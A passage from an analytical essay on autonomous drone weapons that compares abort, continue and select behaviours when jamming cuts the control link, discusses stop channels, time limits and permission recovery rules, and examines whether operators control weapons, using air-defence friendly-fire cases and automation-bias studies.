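Against stationary targets, continuing offers a much better tradeoff than selecting. Continuing gains about 17 hits over aborting for each additional wrong strike, whereas selecting gains only three hits over continuing and adds three wrong strikes. When the targets move, selecting still adds three wrong strikes but gains 21 hits over continuing, or seven for each wrong strike.

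The best behaviour depends on how many hits an army would give up to avoid one wrong strike. With stationary targets, selecting is best if that number is below one, continuing if it is between one and about 17, and aborting if it is higher. With moving targets, selecting is best if the number is below about seven, and aborting if it is higher. Continuing is never best here, because it misses too often to justify even its fairly low rate of wrong strikes.

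The example probably understates the risk of both forms of attack when targets move. A drone that continues to a place the tank has left may hit whatever is there now, and one that selects targets in traffic may hit the wrong target much more often than 8% of the time.

Under the law of war, an army cannot excuse an unlawful strike by pointing to successful ones elsewhere. But officials who approve a lost-link behaviour for thousands of drones accept some rate of wrong strikes, even if they never write that rate down.

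### The adversary's influence on the numbers

The example treats the number of lost links as fixed, but the adversary can raise it by jamming more and the army can lower it with better links. The next table keeps the stationary targets and varies only the number of links lost.

| Links lost | Abort | Continue | Select |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 56 hits, 0.8 wrong | 66 hits, 1.4 wrong | 67 hits, 2.4 wrong |
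| 60 of 100 | 28 hits, 0.4 wrong | 58 hits, 2.2 wrong | 61 hits, 5.2 wrong |
| 90 of 100 | 7 hits, 0.1 wrong | 52 hits, 2.8 wrong | 56.5 hits, 7.3 wrong |

For every ten extra lost links, the army scores seven fewer hits if its drones abort, two fewer if they continue and 1.5 fewer if they select. Aborting therefore gives the adversary the strongest reason to jam. An army that announced that its drones would abort would probably face more jamming than before, so it could not use its old rate of lost links to predict how many hits it would lose.

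Adversaries put jammers beside the things they most want to protect, so the drones that lose their links will often be the ones heading for the most valuable targets. A simple count of hits therefore understates the value lost when drones abort.

Drones that select new targets lose few hits to jamming, but their wrong strikes rise from 2.4 to 7.3 as the number of lost links goes from 20 to 90. An adversary hoping to provoke the kind of accident Senator Gallego (2026) warned about might want those additional wrong strikes, even if jamming saved hardly any tanks.

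Better links reduce the benefit of selecting. With only 20 links lost, selecting instead of continuing adds one hit and one wrong strike. If the targets move, it adds seven hits and one wrong strike, which is the same ratio as before, but the army gains much less overall.

### Commander's intent for machines

A drone that aborts its attack can still do something useful. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point argued this in a 2025 essay for the academy's Modern War Institute. He wanted to give drones a version of commander's intent, the army's term for a statement of the result a commander wants and the key tasks needed to achieve it. Soldiers who know the intent can keep working towards it when they lose contact with headquarters or when the original plan no longer fits.

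Corbett thought current autonomous systems were too rigid because they follow a fixed mission plan and cannot change their tasks without a person. He proposed loading the key tasks before launch in a form that software can use, so that a drone would revert to them whenever jamming cut it off from its operator.

In his example, a ground unit has a list of important enemy systems and a set of areas where it expects to find them. It launches camera drones, some perhaps armed, and jamming soon cuts them off from their operators. Each drone visits the areas in order and uses recognition software to look for anything on the list. When it finds something, it works out the location and flies back towards its operator until the link returns. It then reports the location so that artillery can attack, and the operator gives it a new task.

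The drone itself never attacks. Corbett considered this much less troubling than lethal force without a person's approval, although he acknowledged that the drone's report would probably lead another unit to kill someone. His scheme does not rule out attacks by the drone, because a commander could also make destroying the target one of the key tasks. The drone would then be selecting targets, even if its settings were called "intent".

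This behaviour could recover some of the hits lost by aborting. In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 60 disconnected drones brought back a usable location and that artillery destroyed half of those targets. Aborting would then yield 38 hits instead of 28, which is far fewer than the 58 from continuing against stationary targets but close to the 40 from continuing against moving ones. However, artillery is most likely to miss moving targets, because a drone that flies ten kilometres back at 60 kilometres an hour delivers a location that is ten minutes old.

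The comparison with soldiers also makes the scheme sound more capable than it is. A soldier ordered to destroy tanks in order to protect a village will understand why not to fire at a tank beside the village clinic. A drone has only its list of tasks, without the purpose behind them. Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of a commander's intent to translate for a machine, so his proposal gives a drone more flexibility about what to do next without the judgment that makes soldiers' flexibility safe.

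Corbett said that the necessary technologies existed but that no military drone combined them. Software could already extract tasks from written text, for example, but researchers had done little to apply it to military orders.

### The deactivation dilemma

A commander may need to stop a weapon after its main link has failed, for example because refugees have turned onto the road it is searching or a ceasefire has begun. A separate channel for a stop command would help, and it could be harder to jam than the main link because one short command needs far less data than live video.

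However, an adversary can also attack this channel, by jamming the stop command or sending a false one. Removing the channel removes that weakness, but then nobody can recall the weapon.

Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it attacks unless told to stop, an adversary can jam the channel and keep the commander from stopping it. Requiring continuous permission to attack is safer, but that amounts to a control link with an abort rule, so an adversary can still stop the attack by jamming.

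A designer can limit the damage from a forged command by building the channel so that it can only stop an attack. An adversary who forged a command could then stop an attack, which is much less harmful than choosing a new target. But if one false command could stop every drone in a large attack, it might still decide a battle. An army could require a separate command for each drone, but stopping them all in a real emergency would then take longer.

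American policy calls for both protection against takeover and human control, but doesn't explain how to reconcile them. The 2012 edition directed designers to minimise failures that could let unauthorised people take control of a weapon. The 2023 edition keeps a similar aim and lists the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

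A weapon that ends its own attack satisfies the directive's clause on time and area, and would have satisfied the draft that states discussed in Geneva. Neither text therefore requires a link that a commander can always use. Gallego described the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", which is a generous reading when the link is jammed.

The directive comes closer to such a requirement in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. Operators must be able to intervene and end an attack before the weapon does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming among the causes of failure. On a crewed warship this is fairly easy, because the operator is on board. But unlike the 2012 edition, the 2023 edition also exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and their operators may be far away.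 On a strict reading, a weapon does not qualify as operator-supervised if jamming can prevent its operators from stopping it, though the Pentagon may read the definition more loosely.

### How much time and area limits solve

A timer or a boundary in the weapon's software works without a communications link, so an adversary cannot jam it in the same way. Both limit how much harm a weapon can do after its commander can no longer recall it. If refugees reach the road five minutes into a 40-minute search, they are in danger for up to 35 minutes, but a ten-minute limit would reduce that to at most five.

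A short time limit also makes it easier for a commander to check the surroundings before launch. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 3.3 kilometres in 40 minutes but only about 800 metres in ten. If everyone nearby is on foot, a commander planning a ten-minute search has a much smaller area to check for people who could reach the road in time. Traffic is harder to exclude, because a bus at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in ten minutes.

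A designer could start the time limit when the link fails rather than at launch. A drone could then search for 40 minutes while an operator watches, but have only a few seconds to complete an attack after losing the link. This limits how old the operator's last view of the scene can be, which matters more than the total flight time. A bus can move 50 metres in three seconds and a kilometre in a minute. A drone that loses its link just after an operator has marked a vehicle could therefore finish the attack if only a few seconds remain, and abort if it would take longer.

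Time and area limits don't help the drone tell a tank from a tractor inside the permitted area and time, and spoofing can still lead the drone out of that area. The limits reduce the need to recall a weapon, but a commander who learns of a ceasefire one minute after launch would still want a way to recall it.

### When the signal comes back

Jamming can come and go, so a drone may lose its link and regain it several times in one flight. In a more recent essay for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argued that a weapon should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately", losing permissions at once when conditions get worse and regaining them slowly when conditions improve.

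Oktenli used "permissions" to mean the actions that a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators. He imagined a munition circling above an area its commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys obscure its view. The software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then one condition improves, perhaps because the link briefly returns or the weapon gets one good position update. If the software restores every permission as soon as one reading looks normal, the weapon may attack based on a picture that is still mostly wrong.

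An adversary could exploit this by interfering intermittently. Oktenli pointed out that this can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. It might also make a weapon switch repeatedly between attacking and holding fire, which he called permission flapping. Engineers prevent similar problems in ordinary machines by setting separate thresholds for switching on and off. A heating system, for example, might switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not switch constantly at 20.

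He set out four requirements for a recovery rule:

- Designers should state what evidence each kind of action needs, such as a reliable position or a working link. Navigating would need less than attacking would.
- A serious failure should remove a permission immediately, but one clean image should not cancel out 30 seconds of bad ones.
- A restored permission should apply only to the evidence that justified it. If the software loses the target and finds another, or if its position estimate changes, the weapon needs permission again.
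- Testers should attack the recovery rule itself and record how the weapon's permissions change while they do so.

Oktenli allowed the waiting time to differ between weapons. A defence against a mass attack may have to recover within moments, while a munition near civilians might need an operator's fresh approval. He wanted lawyers to examine the conditions for recovery before a weapon enters service, since they cannot do so during an attack.

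Oktenli's proposal fits existing American policy fairly well. Pentagon rules already call for testing under electronic attack and in degraded conditions. Under the directive, testers must also identify new operating states, and a change in how a weapon moves between states may require them to test the whole weapon again. Oktenli would add a record of permissions over time. He offered no trial results, so his case rests on reasoning, but testers could check it on a range without much difficulty.

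An adversary who knows that jamming reduces a weapon's permissions might jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replied that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could keep navigating, following a target or relaying data, and it might still attack certain kinds of target if several independent sensors agreed.

This is only a partial answer. If a drone may follow a tank but not attack it, the tank is safe from that drone for as long as the jamming lasts. If the drone may attack because readings from its own sensors agree, it is either continuing or selecting, and the risks of that behavior apply. A slow recovery rule also has a drawback that Oktenli did not discuss. Repeated short interruptions could keep a drone from regaining its permissions before its battery runs out.

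He is right, though, that a returning signal should not restore everything at once. A drone should obey a genuine stop command immediately, since stopping by mistake means losing at most one attack, but it should need better evidence before it resumes an attack.

An approval given before the link failed is a harder case. Suppose an operator marks a tank, the link fails for 20 seconds, and the video then shows a tank in roughly the same place. If the software tracked the vehicle without a break, the approval may still be valid. If it lost the vehicle and picked up another, Oktenli's third requirement cancels the approval, and the operator has to look again. Even if tracking was unbroken, the operator should check what has changed around the tank, but a drone already in its final dive may leave no time for that.

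## Does a connected operator control the weapon in practice?

An operator who gets the video back during a drone's final dive can do very little to change where it is going. People who want a live link until impact, and many who would ban weapons without one, assume that a link gives the operator control. If it often doesn't, jamming takes away less control than they think, and a better link restores less.

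### What an operator needs besides a link

Bode and Watts (2021) argued in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, that operators must understand both how a weapon's software chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, and the situation around the target. Operators must also be able to question the software's choice and abort the attack. In practice, this requires time, information and the authority to refuse.

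| Condition | What the operator needs | Effect of speed | Effect of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to look, think and answer | Only seconds remain | The same hours have to cover more targets |
| Information | A view of the target and its surroundings, and news from other units | No chance to ask anyone else | Each target shrinks to a symbol or a cropped picture |
| Understanding | Knowledge of how the software chooses and when it fails | No chance to work out an odd result | Rare mistakes disappear among many correct results |
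| Authority to refuse | Permission to say no, without a penalty for caution | Waiting looks dangerous | Every refusal holds up the queue |

Meeting one requirement for control amply does not make up for failing to meet another. For example, ten minutes to think are of little use to an operator who can see only the target and not its surroundings.

A pilot who finds a lorry and steers a cabled drone into it meets most of these conditions, because flying that way requires looking. The doubts are mainly about operators who approve or supervise software's choices.

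### Crews who sat beside their weapons

Air defence is a good test of those doubts because software has tracked and ranked targets there for decades. Crews usually work on the same ship as the weapon or close to the launchers, so their mistakes rarely result from a broken control link.

Bode and Watts used manufacturers' material, government factsheets, think-tank reports and press coverage to catalogue 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They recorded how each system's automatic functions had grown, how quickly it could fire after detecting a target, and how many targets it could handle at once. Several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds to fire in automatic mode. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

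They then examined four systems whose crews had shot down the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew had never used the ship's Aegis system in combat and misread some of the information it displayed. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently working without its usual command vehicle and large radar, and its crew probably had no access to civilian air traffic data.

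In January 2020 an Iranian crew expecting cruise missiles shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. By Iran's account, the operator asked superiors for authorisation, but the message did not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The crew's link to their weapon worked, but they could not reach anyone who might have told them that the target was an airliner.

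Bode and Watts concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors whose role was minimal but "impossibly complex". Operators have too little to do to stay alert while the system works normally, but when it fails they have seconds to overrule software whose reasoning they have not been following. Bode and Watts also argued that states had come to accept this reduced role without openly debating it.

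In 2020 Stop Killer Robots suggested that defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful human control, partly because a person can override them. Like the campaign, Bode and Watts want a treaty, but they doubt that an override gives the operator much control if there are only seconds to use it.

These incidents were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they show how control can fail but not how often. A mistaken launch that an operator quietly stops is unlikely to appear in such a study. Automation was also not clearly to blame in every case. The Vincennes crew disregarded correct information from their system, and the Iranian crew may have been operating theirs manually.

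### A minute to decide

The Patriot shootings during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a clearer example, because investigators published what the crew knew and how they had trained. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how an American Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down.

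An air-defence crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down an aircraft that their equipment had identified as an anti-radiation missile, killing the pilot and navigator. The missile symbol appeared on their screen heading straight for them, and the aircraft did not reply to an electronic identification query. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew could have held fire, but they lacked much of what they needed to make that decision well:

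- **Information:** Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wide picture of the airspace. They also lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- **Understanding:** The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles drew on types from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms.
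- **Authority to refuse:** The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The crew complied with their rules of engagement. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Bode and Watts wrote that the US Army used the Patriot in automatic mode in this war, which let it fire without further human action once the crew had made it ready. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch. In both accounts, people were supervising the weapon and failed to stop it.

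A Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. Later, on 2 April, two Patriots shot down another American fighter, an F-18, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. In its summary, the board called the system a "substantial success" and said it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. SpaceNews reported that the board also concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

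Both judgements are reasonable. The board said that defence against heavy missile attacks would need to be largely automatic. But the Patriots shot down only nine missiles, and their crews were using procedures suited to a mass attack while the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

After the shootings, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had long worked on the system, said this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

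American law had not prevented the problem. Since 1987, it has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before missile defences of this kind use lethal fire, but nobody has defined what such a decision involves. Hawley thought the military could meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion more readily than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice about military aircraft. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with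 seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often, at an estimated rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not measure mistakes. Without advice, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, or 53%, which is barely better than tossing a coin, so it may have been sensible for them to take advice.

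Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes more directly, by counting how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only switches on the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer.

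| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets did much better than the public, but these rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some people's first answers were already wrong and the advice could not change them from right to wrong. If first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, wrong advice changed roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

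Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but their experiment cannot prove it because the cadets volunteered and took the test three years after the public did. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. This label had no bearing on whether the advice was right in the experiment, although considering it would be sensible in real life. A manufacturer's claims about reliability could influence operators in the same way.

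The experiment may understate automation bias in real operations, because the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A drone operator who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully. The cadets also judged only ten pictures each and were not under fire.

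People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably far too high. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice they received. The figure seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

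They also cited the Vincennes, whose crew, they said, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. However, Bode and Watts reported the Pentagon's finding that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that judgement to people. The crew may therefore have misread correct flight data rather than rejected a correct identification.

These experiments test how individuals respond to advice, whereas the Patriot crew's trust in their system was army policy. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Choosing more skeptical operators would not correct such a policy.

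### Twelve thousand targets a week

In Ukraine the problem may be volume as well as speed. The Cipher Brief described Avengers, an AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and allocate weapons, and Ukrainian officials say the software filters information without replacing human judgement. But The Cipher Brief warned that exhausted analysts might "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly review.

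Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds. If each took five minutes to review, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks. Even an army as short of people as Ukraine's could manage that, and not every identification leads to an attack, so the number alone is not evidence that human approval isn't real. But the targets will not arrive evenly, and many will move before anyone reviews them. The Cipher Brief warned of a risk but gave no review times or error rates to establish whether approval is failing in practice.

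Armies also adopt this kind of software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues note that a unit of 20 people using Maven, an American targeting system, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If that is right, each person handles about 100 times as much work. Much of the work the software took over was probably routine, but some of those 2,000 people might have noticed mistakes.

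The Cipher Brief said that observers had already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. If so, giving operators more time would have changed little unless commanders also demanded greater certainty.

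### Drop the approval, or slow the attacks?

The Cipher Brief suggested that it may sometimes be more ethical to admit that people cannot keep up than to preserve a safeguard that exists only in name. It would keep human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and let supervised systems such as the Octopus interceptor handle mass attacks. Accountability would depend on how people design and manage the whole process, not on an operator's final approval. On this view, weak control is no reason to forgo autonomy, because an army that drops a meaningless approval loses little and its operators no longer take the blame for decisions they could not really make.

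Bode and Watts drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They want international law to set their conditions for human control as strict limits on weapons, and they want states to pause further automation while debating it. They support rigorous training but do not expect it to be enough. To meet their conditions, an army might have to give each operator fewer targets, set a minimum time for review, or stop attacking when too many targets are waiting for review.

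The case for dropping approval is incomplete, because the software may not be safe without people even if they fail to catch its mistakes. The Patriot's software misidentified the Tornado before the crew did, so removing the crew would not have saved the aircraft. As Scharre argued about the Patriot, an operator who misses one mistake may still stop the next. An army that removes approval needs another form of control, such as tight limits set before launch.

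Slowing attacks also has a disadvantage, as the Patriot's authorisation rule showed. Its severity depends largely on who sets the pace. An incoming missile may leave a defender only six seconds to respond, whatever the rules are. An operator usually has longer to judge a lorry on a supply road, and if the operator has only six seconds, the army has probably assigned them too many lorries to assess. The argument for dropping individual approvals is therefore much stronger for air defence than for attacks on ground targets, where an army can often choose to attack more slowly.

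### What evidence would decide it

An armed force could test both arguments by measuring how often operators alone, software alone, and the two together make mistakes. It would need to repeat the test at different speeds and workloads.

In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of which are wrong. Hurried operators spend ten seconds on each target and refuse 2% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Careful operators spend five minutes on each and refuse 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

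| Review | Total time | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 950 | 50 |
| Hurried | About 3 hours | 931 | 49 |
| Careful | About 83 hours | 855 | 10 |

The hurried operators' refusals are little better than random. Removing these operators would add 19 attacks on right targets and only one on a wrong target. Giving them five minutes each would prevent 39 attacks on wrong targets, but it would also prevent 76 on right targets and take about 80 hours of work. If real operators did no better with five minutes than with ten seconds, there would be no case for giving them more time.

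An operator who approves 98% of the software's suggestions may be careless, or the software may be right 98% of the time. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which, but an army could find out by including known false targets in exercises, without telling its operators, and counting how many they refuse.

The error rate of unaided operators matters because they are one of the alternatives to the software. If people working alone would choose 80 wrong targets in every 1,000, software that chooses 50 is an improvement even if the operator's approval is meaningless. If they would choose only 20, the software has made the attacks less accurate, and the operator's approval hides the loss of accuracy.

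The cadets' practice score is the best figure here for how well people with military training identify aircraft unaided. They were wrong 23% of the time, with clear pictures and no time limit, but they were new to the task and trained operators should do better. The cadets also had to call every aircraft friendly or hostile. An operator in combat can often decline to attack when unsure, so a fair test would have to allow that choice.
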